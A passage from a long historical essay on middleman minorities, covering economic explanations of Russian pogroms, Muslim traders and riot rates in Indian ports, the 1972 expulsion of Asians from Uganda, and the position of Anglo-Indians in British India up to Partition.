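| High grain prices during turmoil, if all grain traders are Jewish rather than 17.6%, the lowest share in the Pale | 8.3 points higher |

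These effects are large compared with the average chance of a pogrom in any square and year, which was 0.5%. When a crop failure and high prices coincided during political turmoil, the predicted chance ranged from zero in places with the fewest Jewish middlemen to 12.5% in places where all the moneylenders and grain traders were Jewish. Hunger alone did not have this effect. The famine of 1891, the worst in the empire's history up to then, came in a politically stable period and set off no wave of pogroms.

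Other Jewish occupations did not raise the risk. Merchants who sold goods unrelated to farming were also middlemen, but during a crisis, towns where Jews dominated that trade had no more pogroms than other towns. The economists estimate that one more Jewish moneylender and one more Jewish grain trader raised the risk as much as 670 more Jewish residents did. That figure is imprecise, but even the cautious version is above 360.

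### Why lenders stopped waiting

Grosfeld and colleagues explain the pattern through debt. Peasants borrowed at planting time and repaid after the harvest, and grain traders let customers pay later when prices were high. If the harvest failed, lenders commonly extended or forgave the loan, which made them a kind of insurer. The authorities would send a policeman to seize a debtor's valuables or arrest him if lenders insisted on payment, but lenders held back because a peasant who got through a bad year would borrow again.

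An invented example shows how this depends on expected future business. Suppose a lender earns 1 rouble a year from a peasant. He could recover 5 roubles now by having the police take the peasant's cow, but that would end their dealings. If their business has a 90% chance of continuing each year, the lender can expect nine more years and 9 roubles, so he forgives the debt. If the chance falls to 50%, he can expect one more year and 1 rouble, so he sends for the police, even though he is no greedier or more hostile than before.

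Political turmoil lowers that chance. After revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, former serfs feared that his successor would bring back serfdom. Wars threatened peasants with conscription or displacement, and revolutions threatened property owners with confiscation. Even debtors who sincerely promised to pay next year could not make the promise credible, so lenders wanted their money at once, when debtors had none. Some debtors may have attacked before any demand came, because they expected one. Where most lenders were Jewish, conflicts between borrowers and lenders were also ethnic conflicts.

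The economists Rachel Kranton and Anand Swamy had earlier described something similar in nineteenth-century India, when peasants attacked moneylenders in the Deccan Riots. Colonial legal reforms, rather than a political crisis, had undermined the long-term dealings between them.

### Scapegoating and other explanations

Grosfeld and colleagues argue against the older explanation, that the majority blamed Jews for whatever went wrong, because people looking for a scapegoat should have attacked Jews whatever their work and in every famine. They also consider whether turmoil merely made it easier to get away with violence. But in 1881 the authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part in pogroms and tried 2,359 of them. The effect of Jewish moneylenders and grain traders was also about as strong in the first two waves as after 1917, when law enforcement had collapsed.

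Most historians now reject the older view that the tsar's officials organised the pogroms to redirect popular anger, because police records show officials trying to prevent attacks that they considered dangerous to the state. A model in which a threatened government sacrifices a minority to save itself therefore fits the Russian case poorly, even though the attacks came when the government was in trouble.

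This evidence is strong against the idea that any Jew was an equally good scapegoat for any misfortune. It is weaker against the narrower idea that hungry people blame whoever holds the grain and the debts. That would explain why moneylenders and grain traders mattered, but not why they were safe during famines without turmoil. The arrests are not decisive either, because they came after the riots, and rioters may have acted in the hope of leniency. Police also failed to stop some of the worst pogroms of the second wave.

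The economists accept that hatred also played a part. During turmoil, pogroms were about 2 percentage points more likely in places with a record of violence against Jews before 1800. But they found no evidence that hostile neighbours had pushed Jews into lending and grain trading, which could have meant that old hatred explained the whole pattern. After they adjusted for how far Jews and non-Jews worked in separate occupations generally, Jews made up no larger a share of either trade in places with more antisemitism. They also compared neighbouring squares and found that, in a crisis, a pogrom was 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points more likely in the square where more of the middlemen were Jewish. They calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to matter about twice as much as everything they measured to account for the results.

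The debt mechanism is the least supported part of the argument, because the data include no loan records. Nobody has shown that lenders in the affected places called in their debts while lenders elsewhere waited. The data also cover only attacks on Jews, so we can't tell whether debtors turned on non-Jewish moneylenders in the same years, as we would expect if debt was the main cause. The occupational figures date from 1897, after the first wave of pogroms had driven many Jews away. This probably makes the measured effects too small, since Jewish middlemen left places with pogroms at a higher rate than other Jews did.

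The mechanism explains less about the wave that began in 1917. After the state collapsed, the size of the local Jewish population mattered much more than before, which suggests that mobs and militias were attacking Jews regardless of occupation. Survivors of the successive waves moved to the United States or to large cities such as Kiev, where they had a better chance of escaping notice.

### What Muslim traders offered

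Jewish lenders and their borrowers needed each other, which kept the peace in most years. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, the economist Saumitra Jha (2013) asks what kind of mutual need lasts longer. He starts with a town of locals and outsiders, where the outsiders can leave more easily. If the two groups compete, a strong local who attacks an outsider can take his property and may also frighten off a rival. If the outsiders supply something that locals lack, an attack drives away suppliers and raises prices for everyone who stays.

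Complementarity protects outsiders for long only if they share the gains and locals can neither seize nor copy what makes them useful. Locals could seize a warehouse or a machine, for example, and they could learn a craft. A few traders who face no competition can charge high prices, and in a crisis desperate neighbours may value the traders' wealth more than future business with them. Jha thinks closed trading communities are vulnerable for this reason, and his examples include the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa, where Uganda expelled them in 1972.

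From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim traders in Indian ports met all these conditions. The pilgrimage to Mecca brought merchants together in what was then the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims could not enter. Hindus could not seize a network of contacts across the ocean, and the pilgrimage was too big for them to set up a rival. On land, Hindus could copy Muslim trade by passing goods along in short stages, but most sea routes could not be divided this way. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the trade, so Muslims competed with each other and local people got better prices.

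Membership was therefore more open than in the Pale, where the state decided what Jews could do. In the eleventh century a group of Gujarati Hindus converted to Islam and became the Bohras, whose name comes from the Gujarati word for trading.

The town of Somnath shows how much Hindus valued this trade. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked its temple, an attack that is one of the most bitterly remembered events in Hindu-Muslim history. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he could settle in the neighboring port.

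### Later riots in the old ports

European ships had ended Muslim dominance of the ocean trade by the early eighteenth century. Jha mainly tests whether Hindus and Muslims still got along better in the old ports long afterwards. He identified the ports from travellers' accounts and other historical sources, then counted Hindu-Muslim riots there and in other towns between 1850 and 1950.

About 10% of the medieval ports had at least one riot in that century, compared with 42% of other towns. After allowing for geography and medieval history, Jha estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots and were roughly 25 percentage points less likely to have any. The ports had fewer riots even though they were poorer and slightly more religiously mixed than other towns, and both traits usually go with more violence.

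Several further comparisons point to medieval sea trade rather than to trade or the coast in general:

- Towns that were seaports in 1907 were no more peaceful than others once he allowed for their medieval history.
- Thirteen medieval ports silted up and lost their shipping, but they had about as few riots as the rest. Continued trade therefore can't explain the difference.
- Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy Muslim networks, tended to have more riots. So did towns with Mughal mints, where Hindus and Muslims had probably competed for the favour of the court.

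Muslim traders might have picked towns that were already tolerant. Jha checked this using the medieval coastline. Ships needed shelter from the monsoon, so a town near a natural inlet was more likely to become a port, however its people felt about Muslims. Comparisons based on these inlets also suggest fewer riots in the ports, but most are too imprecise to rule out the possibility that being a port had no effect on whether a town had any riots. Only 17% of the towns with natural harbours that never became ports had a riot, so part of the raw gap between 10% and 42% probably reflects location, or patchy reporting from small coastal towns, rather than trade.

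Jha argues that local institutions sustained the habit of peace for two centuries after its cause disappeared. His best example is the Bohras of Surat, a port in Gujarat. Their religious leaders guide members towards trades that Hindus tend to avoid, such as hardware, and pay for clinics and disaster relief that also serve non-Bohras. One Bohra told him in 2007 that the people running an apartment complex in a mostly non-Muslim area of Surat had refused to rent to Muslims, but changed their answer when they learned that the person asking was a Bohra.

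Ahmedabad, less than 140 miles away, developed differently. It was a political capital where Muslim and Hindu artisans depended on the same patrons. Each caste and religious group lived in its own walled enclosure and barred the gates at night.

A 2005 national survey suggests that Surat is not unusual. In districts with a medieval port as their headquarters, Muslims made up about 18% of the urban population but nearly 40% of the small traders. They were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours, whereas Muslims in other towns were poorer than theirs. They were also 7 percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to say that their neighbourhood had a lot of conflict.

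The legacy weakened over time. Between 1950 and 1995 the old ports had about half as many riots as similar towns, compared with a fifth as many earlier, and by 1995 most of the ports had had at least one riot.

### Gujarat in 2002

In February 2002 a fire on a train at Godhra, in Gujarat, killed dozens of Hindu passengers, and mobs attacked Muslims across the state. Dhattiwala and Biggs (2012), in *The Political Logic of Ethnic Violence*, put the number of Muslims killed at at least a thousand. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) governed the state, and many people considered its government complicit.

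Jha studied the two months of violence that followed. He found that Gujarat's medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have riots, and that the riots in places such as Surat were smaller. In Ahmedabad the violence lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people. At the next state election the BJP's vote share rose from 43% to 49%, but in the medieval ports it fell by nearly 7 points relative to other towns in the same districts.

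Elections also affected where violence broke out. Dhattiwala and Biggs compared 216 towns and rural areas and found that killing was most likely where the BJP faced the closest contest, less likely where the party was weak, and least likely where it was strong. In *‘Unfinished business’*, Jha (2014) finds that rioting became more likely where political competition centred on towns in which Hindus and Muslims had long been economic rivals.

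Russian officials mostly tried to stop the pogroms, while in Gujarat the killing followed the governing party's electoral interests. Among the old ports, one that had spent a century less under Muslim rulers was about 8 percentage points less likely to have a riot between 1850 and 1950. Jha suggests that traders who could not count on a friendly ruler had more reason to build good relations with their neighbours.

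### When complementarity fails

The two studies agree on how complementarity protects a minority. Each side refrains from harming the other because it expects to gain from the other later, so anything that makes the future uncertain removes the protection. The pogroms are consistent with this account, even though Jews in the Pale rarely competed with the peasants who attacked them. Credit is especially fragile because the lender has already delivered, so a debtor may escape his debt by driving the lender out. By contrast, a weaver who drives out a shipper loses his market and gains only what he can loot.

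Jewish moneylenders were also replaceable. Almost two-thirds of the moneylenders in the Pale were not Jewish, so peasants could hope to borrow elsewhere. Grosfeld and colleagues cite a study of Germany by Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali, which found that Protestants began to compete with Jews as moneylenders after the Reformation lifted the religious ban on charging interest. Violence against Jews followed in Protestant areas but not in Catholic ones.

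Jews fared much better where they had something others could not copy. After Spain expelled them in 1492, many settled in the Ottoman port of Salonica and brought Atlantic trading links that local Muslims lacked. Enough of them came to compete with each other, and Jha counts about four centuries of peaceful coexistence there.

Complementarity did not last even in the best cases. Muslim traders in Gujarat lost their advantage when Europeans found their own route across the Indian Ocean, which neither the traders nor their Hindu neighbours could have prevented. But by then the traders had spent centuries building guilds, charities and joint businesses with Hindus, and these kept working afterwards. A Jewish moneylender in the Pale had little comparable to rely on, since his safety depended largely on what each borrower expected to need from him the next year.

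## South Asians in Uganda

South Asian traders in Uganda, known there as Asians, depended much more on the law than the Muslim merchants of medieval Gujarat, whose trading contacts nobody could take from them. British rule, from 1894 to 1962, brought most of the Asians to Uganda and kept Africans out of several trades that Asians worked in. After independence, an African government changed those rules.

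### How British rule made a trading minority

In the 1890s Britain brought about 32,000 Indian labourers to East Africa to build a railway inland from the coast, but only about a quarter settled. Shopkeepers did more to create Uganda's Indian community than these labourers did. In *The Asian Question*, Mamdani (2022) describes how the merchant Allidina Visram, who had made his fortune in Zanzibar and Mombasa, set up a string of small shops in Uganda that other Indians came to run. The colonial administration recruited more Indians to work in its offices.

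Britain wanted cotton for its textile mills. African farmers grew it on their own land, and Asians bought the crop and ran the ginneries that separate the fibre from the seed. Asians also sold imported salt, sugar and soap to farmers who now had cash. When rubber prices crashed after the First World War, two rich Indian families, the Mehtas and the Madhvanis, bought up British plantations and planted sugar.

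*The new position of East Africa's Asians* (Tandon and Raphael, 1984) notes that the law barred Africans in Uganda from owning ginneries and that credit ordinances discouraged banks from lending to them. A 1938 ordinance limited where Asians could trade in the countryside. Officials presented it as protection for African traders, but it strengthened the Asian hold on the towns, where Africans had little chance of opening a shop. According to the African Economic History Network's *Reconstructing Income Inequality in a Colonial Cash Crop Economy*, the average Asian household in the 1930s earned nearly 30 times as much as the average African household, and the average European household about 60 times as much.

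The 1961 census counted 77,400 Asians, about 1% of the population. A common estimate puts their share of national income at a fifth, while The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room* attributes about 90% of tax revenue to them. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the second includes taxes that Asian firms collected from their customers.

### From boycott to work permits

The first major boycott of Asian trade came in 1959 in Buganda, a kingdom in central Uganda. Its leader, Augustine Kamya, was an aspiring businessman. His movement wanted to end British rule, raise the standing of the kings and put Africans in charge of trade in the small towns, according to Awaaz Magazine's *1959 and 1972*. Over seven months, African businessmen took over small trading centres and transport services from Asians. About 10,000 African workers lost their jobs, and supporters of the boycott burned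 the farms of peasants who broke it. Business rivals thus led the boycott and gained from it, as Bonacich's model of middleman minorities predicts.

Asians disagreed about how to prepare for independence. The main Asian organisation in Uganda asked for reserved seats in the new parliament. Younger radicals thought such seats would give a false sense of security and blocked the plan.

The 1962 constitution gave automatic citizenship only to people whose families had roots in the country, and Mamdani guesses that no more than 10% of Asians qualified. The others had two years to register, and had to renounce any other citizenship within three months of registering. Most waited until the last few months of the two years, which African leaders took as a sign of doubtful loyalty.

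This last rule disqualified thousands of people. *The Making of Citizenship* (Held, 2022) examines a 1970 report that President Milton Obote commissioned on the applications. About 28,000 Asians had applied and 15,000 had received certificates, but officials accepted only 5,145 people as citizens. Some 4,500 thought registration completed the process and never renounced their British status. About 790 gave their papers to the British High Commission, but officials found no evidence that it had sent the papers on to London. Others missed the deadline, some by only a few days, while waiting for the British Home Office, and were left stateless. Despite the 28,000 applications, officials took the low total as proof that Asians had no commitment to Uganda.

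Obote treated rich and poor Asians differently. He had little support in Buganda, and Mamdani argues that he relied on Asian merchants and manufacturers as a counterweight to its landowners. But in 1969 his government made most non-citizens apply for permits to work and licences to trade. Harkisan Mulji, a 55-year-old tailor with a British passport, was one of those it ordered to leave. He could not leave because Britain had not yet given him permission to enter. The day after his deadline passed, a court sentenced him to a month in prison. Britain's permission arrived six days later, but he still had to serve his sentence.

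### Britain and its Asian passport holders

Mulji needed permission because Britain had changed its law. In 1967–68 between half and two-thirds of East Africa's Asians were British subjects or had British protection, and they had assumed they could move to Britain whenever they liked. As Kenya restricted Asian jobs and trade, and rumours spread that Britain would stop admitting them, 13,600 moved to Britain in 1967 and another 12,800 in the first two months of 1968.

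Parliament passed the Commonwealth Immigrants Act 1968 in six days, according to Statewatch's *ECHR*. British citizens from overseas lost the right to enter freely unless they had a family connection with Britain, such as a grandfather born there. The rule spared most white settlers and excluded most Asians. The government instead offered vouchers to 1,500 heads of household a year. By January 1970, 6,992 applications were waiting.

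Some people travelled without vouchers. The European Commission of Human Rights' *East African Asians* (1970) includes the case of an 18-year-old from Kenya who reached Dover that January with a British passport. Officials refused him entry, held him in Canterbury prison and put him on a ship to Calais. France sent him back, and he spent another month in prison before Britain let him in for three months.

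He was one of 31 people who complained to the Commission, which then examined cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. In December 1973 it found by 8 votes to 3 that Britain had subjected 25 of them to degrading treatment. Melbourne Law School's *East African Asians v The United Kingdom* explains the reasoning. The Commission accepted Britain's point that the convention gave nobody a right to enter their own country, but rejected its argument that only physical acts could be degrading. It held that lowering a person's rank or reputation could be degrading if it was severe enough, and that singling people out by race could be a special affront to their dignity. It found evidence of a racial motive in speeches members of Parliament made while debating the law.

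The other six applicants lost. They were British protected persons, a status for people from protectorates rather than colonies, and Britain had controlled their entry since 1962. Uganda had been a protectorate, so the finding did little to help many of the Asians born there.

It also had limited legal force, because the final decision lay with the Committee of Ministers, on which European governments sat. The Committee's *East African Asians against the United Kingdom* (1994) records that in 1977 the ministers failed to reach a two-thirds majority on the 25 cases and took no further action. By then Britain had let all 31 applicants settle and had raised the annual quota to 5,000 vouchers. It did not agree to publish the Commission's report until 1994.

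### Ninety days

General Idi Amin overthrew Obote in January 1971 and looked for support in Buganda, where landowners and traders resented both Obote and the Asians. That October he ordered a count of all Asians and made them put their thumbprints on the forms, as colonial officials had once made Africans do. In December he summoned Asian leaders and accused their community of corruption, sending money abroad and keeping apart socially. They answered him point by point and said that only the government had the power to change the economy. Mamdani considers this a failure of imagination. But Tandon and Raphael think Amin had probably made up his mind when he took power, so a better answer might have made no difference.

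On 4 August 1972 Amin announced that Asians with British nationality had 90 days to leave. He soon added other foreign nationals, and for a time Ugandan citizens too. He later exempted citizens, but they had to prove their status, and officials cancelled the papers of an estimated 15,000, often because they could not produce a document such as a birth certificate. Most of the rest left because they feared the soldiers. Between 1,500 and 5,000 Asians remained after the deadline.

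Estimates of the number expelled range from 50,000 in Tandon and Raphael to 80,000 in Held. Tandon and Raphael's estimate has the firmest basis, because they list where people went and their main figures add up to about 49,000. Held's is close to the whole Asian population at independence, many of whom had emigrated before the expulsion.

| Destination | People |
|---|---|
| Britain | 27,140 |
| India | 10,000 |
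| Canada | 6,000 |
| United Nations camps in Europe and Morocco | 4,000 |
| United States | 1,000 |
| Pakistan | 1,000 |

At first the British government tried to avoid taking in the Asians. It sent a minister to ask Amin to relent or allow more time, and a junior minister at home called Britain "already a crowded island". After about six weeks, when Amin's soldiers had begun to arrest and beat Europeans as well, the government accepted that Amin was serious and set up a board to resettle the Asians. In a letter that Mamdani cites, a Home Office official preferred to admit them as refugees, whether or not they technically were. Admitting them as refugees made their entry an act of charity and left the 1968 law unchanged. In January 1973 the home secretary announced that Britain would not take in another whole community in this way.

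Mamdani, one of those expelled, objects to accounts that treat them only as victims. He notes that there was no large-scale loss of life, although letters from some families describe soldiers robbing them at roadblocks and raping women. At least 12,000 people had been unable to work in Uganda or enter Britain, and many of them slept in temples and mosques. He says they celebrated the expulsion order because it forced Britain to admit them. When he later asked friends and former neighbours, more than 90% said they would not want to return to life before the expulsion. His survey was informal, and they may simply have preferred the lives they had since built elsewhere.

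### What happened to the property

The departing Asians left behind 5,655 businesses, farms and estates. The Independent, a Ugandan magazine, reports that a new body, the Departed Asians Property Custodian Board, allocated houses and shops to African tenants. The political scientist Meghan Garrity writes in Good Authority (2022) that Amin's military allies got most of the benefit and that peasants and urban workers were no better off. Amin used the state to seize the property and gave much of it to the men who kept him in power, whereas the elite in Bramoullé and Morault's model leaves the plunder to the majority.

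Manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds between 1972 and 1979. The expulsion clearly contributed. Many of the people who took over the seized businesses had never run one, and they lacked the previous owners' standing with suppliers. Awaaz Magazine's *Fifty Years after the Uganda Asian Expulsion, a New 'Invisible' Crop Rises* stresses that the country also lost the money Asians had used to finance trade. It is less clear how much of the decline the expulsion caused, because Amin also governed badly in other ways. Daily Monitor's *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin* argues that the debt crisis that hit much of Africa would have hurt Uganda even if the Asians had stayed.

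Amin issued decrees on compensation in 1972 and 1973, according to Daily Monitor's *Aftermath of the Asian expulsion on Uganda's economy*, but Uganda had still not settled the claims by 1984. That year, three elderly claimants asked the High Court in London to review Britain's decision to stop negotiating for them, and lost. The Madhvani and Mehta companies had returned to Uganda by then, but few families had.

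Yoweri Museveni, who became president in 1986, invited the expelled Asians back. Several hundred owners of large properties reclaimed them in the 1990s, but few small owners returned. COMPAS's *Four decades after the expulsion of Ugandan Asians* reports that people with modest losses generally wanted compensation instead, and that newcomers from South Asia now outnumber those who returned. Lawyers sought out small owners in Britain and Canada, hoping to get power of attorney and eventually the property itself, and Awaaz Magazine reports that corrupt claimants took most of the property that had survived.

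The newcomers are in much the same position as the earlier Asian community. To be a Ugandan citizen by birth, a person must belong to one of the indigenous groups listed in the 1995 constitution, so Asians cannot qualify, however long their families have lived there. Museveni calls Asians investors, and they enjoy privileges that local businesspeople lack, but they have no right to stay.

### Were they sojourners?

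By 1969 many Ugandan Asians fit poorly with Bonacich's picture of sojourners who keep their wealth movable. That year's census recorded 25,657 citizens among 74,308 Asians, and about 12,000 more people had applications pending, so roughly half the community had taken or sought citizenship. The richest families had put their money into sugar estates and factories, which are hard to sell quickly. *Despite dislocations* (2018), a study of Uganda's Indians, describes people whose idea of home included both India and East Africa.

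Other behaviour fits her account better. Families married within their own communities, and the wealthy moved money abroad, for instance by overstating the price of imports and banking the difference in London. But Tandon and Raphael attribute much of this to insecurity about the future, describing Asians who acted like sojourners because they expected to be forced out. This supports Bonacich's claim that hostility isolates a group more than it supports her starting point.

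She also expects a trading minority to face more hostility when its local competitors gain a government of their own, and the history of East Africa as a whole supports this. Kenya used permits and licences to replace Asian traders, and Tanzania nationalised much of the business that Asians owned. Neither country ordered a mass expulsion, but each lost about 40% of its Asian population within roughly a decade of independence. Amin's expulsion was much faster and crueller, but Asians were under pressure to leave all three countries.

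Marrying Africans might have made Ugandan Asians safer, but too few did so to tell. Citizenship gave little protection. Garrity catalogued 139 mass expulsions between 1900 and 2020 and found that governments which claim to be removing foreigners often remove citizens of the same origin too. In Uganda, a second nationality protected Asians better than Ugandan citizenship did. Many who had failed to renounce their British nationality in time were able to recover it and go to Britain. People who had followed Uganda's rules exactly could end up stateless, and about 340 heads of families waited in United Nations camps because Britain at first refused to let them join their wives and children.

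## Anglo-Indians in British India

Unlike Asians in Uganda, whose families came from a third country, Anglo-Indians descended from the colonizers, usually through a European man and an Indian woman. Law and custom ranked them between the British and other Indians. Officials called them Eurasians until 1911, when the census adopted "Anglo-Indian", a name that had previously meant a Briton living in India. They were always few, and the 1901 census counted 87,030 of them in a population of 294 million.

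### Encouragement and exclusion

The East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, at first wanted its soldiers to marry locally. In 1687 its directors offered a pagoda (a gold coin) to the mother of each child born to a soldier and an Indian wife at Madras. *Decolonising Anglo-Indians* (Charlton-Stevens, 2012) describes a period when Anglo-Indian sons with influential fathers could become Company officers or civil servants, and daughters married officers.

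In 1791 the Company barred people of mixed descent from all but its lowest posts. Mills (1996) writes in *Some Comments on Stereotypes of the Anglo-Indians (Part II)* that by 1795 the army would take them only as drummers, fifers, farriers and the like. The Company often ignored its own rule when it needed clerks, and most of those already in its service kept their posts. Daughters could still marry well. As late as 1830, petitioners claimed that every senior staff officer in Calcutta had a wife of Indian descent.

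Historians give two main reasons for the ban. One is patronage, because closing posts to local sons left more posts for directors to give to young men in England. The other is fear that a large mixed population might lead a revolt, as had happened in Haiti. The uprising there began in August 1791, so it explains the later restrictions more easily than the first one. The exceptions fit both motives, since a drummer's post had little value as patronage and drummers do not command troops. The historian Christopher Hawes warns against a third account, popular among Anglo-Indian writers, in which the British set out to ruin the community. He considers many of the cases they cite misleading.

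Some of the excluded men took their military skills to Indian princes, including James Skinner, who later founded a famous cavalry regiment. Stonequist would predict this response to exclusion by a dominant group. But when the Company went to war with the princes, it appealed to these officers for support, and many changed sides.

Others petitioned Parliament, including John Ricketts, a Calcutta customs official who took it a list of grievances in 1829. Anglo-Indians could not get senior posts because they were not British, and the Company also kept them out of junior posts in the courts, police and revenue service. Outside the main cities they came under Islamic criminal law, and no civil law covered their marriages. An act of 1833 eased some of these restrictions. But around the same time, new schools began teaching English to Indians, who could then compete for the clerical work that Anglo-Indians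 had come to depend on.

### Railways, telegraphs and the Auxiliary Force

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled, and Britain briefly lost control of much of northern India. Anglo-Indians generally supported the British. One of them, the telegraph operator George Brendish, was surrounded at his post when he sent a warning that reputedly saved the Punjab for Britain. The British government took over from the Company the following year, and over the next few decades Anglo-Indians gained secure jobs in the services that moved troops and messages.

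The railways mattered most. They placed Anglo-Indians above Indian workers and below men recruited in Britain, some of whom arrived with no experience and took charge of people who had plenty. Figures that the government gave to Indian legislators soon after 1919 show how this worked for guards on the North-Western Railway:

| Class of guard | Europeans | Anglo-Indians | Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs | Others |
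|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (highest) | 145 | 111 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 150 | 108 | 50 |
| A (lowest) | 0 | 0 | 558 | 8 |

The government reserved two-thirds of telegraph service posts for Anglo-Indians from 1902 until 1920. In 1935 they still held about 70% of posts in the customs service that guarded the major ports against smuggling. That figure includes Domiciled Europeans, who lived permanently in India but claimed purely European descent.

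The British paid Anglo-Indians more than they would have paid Indians partly because Anglo-Indians spoke English and were willing to move to remote stations, but Charlton-Stevens argues that the main reason was security. Britain had too few troops to hold all of India at once and relied on moving them quickly by rail. In 1907 C. J. Stevenson-Moore, the acting head of criminal intelligence, proposed a special police reserve of Europeans and Eurasians because he thought no other group's loyalty was certain.

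His superiors did not adopt the plan. The government had also disbanded three Eurasian military units by 1870, partly because they cost as much as British troops, and it turned down repeated requests for an Anglo-Indian regiment until 1916. It evidently valued Anglo-Indian loyalty but was unwilling to pay for a standing force.

Part-time soldiers were cheaper than full-time ones. The Auxiliary Force, a successor to earlier volunteer units, admitted only Europeans and Anglo-Indians. Roy Nissen, who joined the East Indian Railway as an accountant in 1924, recalled that the railway gave him three conditions to sign, one of which was to join the force. The railway had its own regiment and paid him for time spent in training camps. The authorities called out the force to break strikes, guard stations and contain civil disobedience. "We were the buffer", Nissen told an interviewer in 1989. He thought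 the aim was to avoid a repeat of Amritsar, where soldiers had shot hundreds of people in an unarmed crowd in 1919.

Sir Henry Gidney, who led the main Anglo-Indian association between the wars, said that his community supplied 27,000 of the force's 34,000 men, or about 80%. Elsewhere he put the share at three-quarters, the figure Mills also gives. Gidney was bargaining for protection when he cited these numbers. Since 27,000 would have been at least a third of all Anglo-Indian males in the 1931 census, including children, he was probably counting Domiciled Europeans as well. Anglo-Indians clearly made up most of the force, but the exact share is uncertain.

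C. N. Weston, a teacher in Bangalore, wrote in 1938 that the force often had to fire and kill, and that this naturally led Indians to hate Anglo-Indians. Mills objects to calling the men lackeys, since many would have had no job if they had refused to enlist. She also rejects the idea that the community was always pro-British. The brother of one senior Anglo-Indian policeman, for example, joined the Indian National Army, which fought against Britain in the Second World War.

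### Who counted as Anglo-Indian

The government classified Anglo-Indians as "statutory natives of India" for employment and as European British subjects for defence. A railwayman could therefore be treated as Indian when he applied for promotion but as British when a strike began. The Government of India Act of 1935 defined an Anglo-Indian as someone born and settled in India with a European ancestor in the male line, so the child of an Indian father and a European mother did not qualify.

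Anglo-Indians pale enough to pass as European had a strong financial reason to try. In 1914 the Eastern Bengal Railway paid European station masters 250 to 300 rupees and Indian ones 35 to 100. Officials who checked the 1911 census in certain towns found that three-tenths of the people listed as Europeans were Anglo-Indians. One Anglo-Indian soldier in the First World War told his comrades that his visiting mother was a faithful old nursemaid. Army pay also encouraged passing. The Anglo-Indian Force, which the government finally approved in 1916, offered 25 rupees a month, while a transport unit reserved for Europeans paid 168 and was widely known to contain hundreds of Anglo-Indians.

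Some Indian Christians likewise passed as Anglo-Indians. Gidney's association had little money for schools and relief, and it began to ask applicants for proof of parentage. Its members had resented the same demand from the government and private employers.

Passing resembled the escape hatch that Degler described in Brazil, except that it was unofficial and depended on complexion and on other people keeping the secret. It helped many families but weakened the community, which lost some of its most successful members and looked smaller in each census. Gidney's successor, Frank Anthony, called passing "renegadism".

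### Bargaining over posts and seats

A constitutional reform in 1919 created legislatures in which elected Indians could question the government. These members soon asked why Anglo-Indians held so many railway jobs, and some wanted the posts to go to "pure-blooded Indians". Officials replied that Anglo-Indians were legally Indian, but gradually opened the posts to competitive examination. Indian candidates often had university degrees, while Anglo-Indians had relied on promotion through experience.

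Pay fell as well. Under the scale introduced in 1931, a new telegraph operator could expect an average of about 83 rupees a month over 22 years, compared with 191 before 1925. Gidney said that nobody could keep up an Anglo-Indian way of life on such wages. His case was hard to argue because he was asking for more money than Indians received for the same work. An article in the *Calcutta Review* had already observed in 1879 that an Anglo-Indian bootmaker might make a better boot but would always have to charge more for it.

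Gidney therefore stopped seeking equality with Europeans and presented Anglo-Indians as an Indian minority that needed protection. He lobbied in London until the House of Lords added safeguards for Anglo-Indian jobs to the 1935 act. The secretary of state for India then called the safeguards "purely declaratory", and they became quotas only after further pressure.

Even a quota that preserved the number of jobs could make those jobs worse. Anglo-Indians and Domiciled Europeans held 1,881 subordinate posts in the post and telegraph department at the end of 1933, including 1,314 as telegraph operators and supervisors. Gidney calculated that the government's plan would give them about 1,912 posts, but only 512 as operators and supervisors. About 1,400 would be clerical posts, mostly in the postal branch, where few of them had ever worked.

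In 1942 the British minister Sir Stafford Cripps came to India to offer self-government after the war, and Anglo-Indian leaders learned that they could not expect to keep their safeguards. Gidney died about a month later. Anthony, who took over the association, told members to save their wartime wages and think of themselves as "Indian by nationality, Anglo-Indian by community". The head of the Punjab branch protested that the association ought to be pro-British. Anthony also hoped that Britain would give the community's schools a large grant as a parting settlement, but it never did.

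The Congress party, which led the independence movement, gave Anglo-Indians three seats in the assembly that wrote India's constitution. The constitution, in force from 1950, let the president nominate up to two Anglo-Indians to the lower house of parliament and state governors nominate others to state legislatures. It also protected their school grants and reserved posts for them in the railways, customs, post and telegraphs for ten years, with the number of reserved posts falling by about a tenth every two years.

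### Partition

Britain divided its Indian empire into India and Pakistan in August 1947. Hindus and Sikhs fought Muslims, more than a million people died, and millions fled across the new borders. Anglo-Indians had spent decades policing crowds for a government that could no longer protect them. If both sides tend to turn on a go-between when order collapses, they should have turned on Anglo-Indians then, just as Indo-Europeans were attacked in Indonesia after Japan's surrender.

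McMenamin (2006), in *The Curious Exclusion of Anglo-Indians from the Mass Slaughter during the Partition*, finds that rioters largely spared Anglo-Indians. She drew on interviews with 38 people, 30 of them Anglo-Indians. None knew of an Anglo-Indian relative or friend attacked by rioters, though one had heard of two Anglo-Indian nurses thrown off a train.

Several had been close to the killing. Bill Barlow, a railway apprentice, patrolled a street in Kharagpur with a rifle while Hindus in a temple and Muslims in a mosque shot at each other over his patrol's heads. The men in the mosque gave the patrol a meal, and those in the temple gave them sweets. Brian Birch's father drove refugee trains through the Punjab, where attackers repeatedly stopped him, killed the passengers and let him drive on. Connie Grindall crossed into Pakistan by train as a teenager with her family and another Anglo-Indian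 couple. Her father, waiting for them, had heard that only the driver and guard had survived.

McMenamin attributes this to goodwill. She thinks Indians may have resented Anglo-Indians as servants of the British but liked them too well to attack them. The meals in Kharagpur and memories of the help that Anglo-Indians gave to refugees of every religion support her view. Other testimony suggests simpler reasons. Birch thought the attackers left his father alone because the quarrel had nothing to do with Anglo-Indians, and spared the train crews because somebody had to move the trains. One mob pulled an Anglo-Indian named Melville Killoway off a train, found that he was circumcised and took him for a Muslim. The mob had no particular affection for him, but spared his life when he showed that he was on neither side by reciting the Lord's Prayer.

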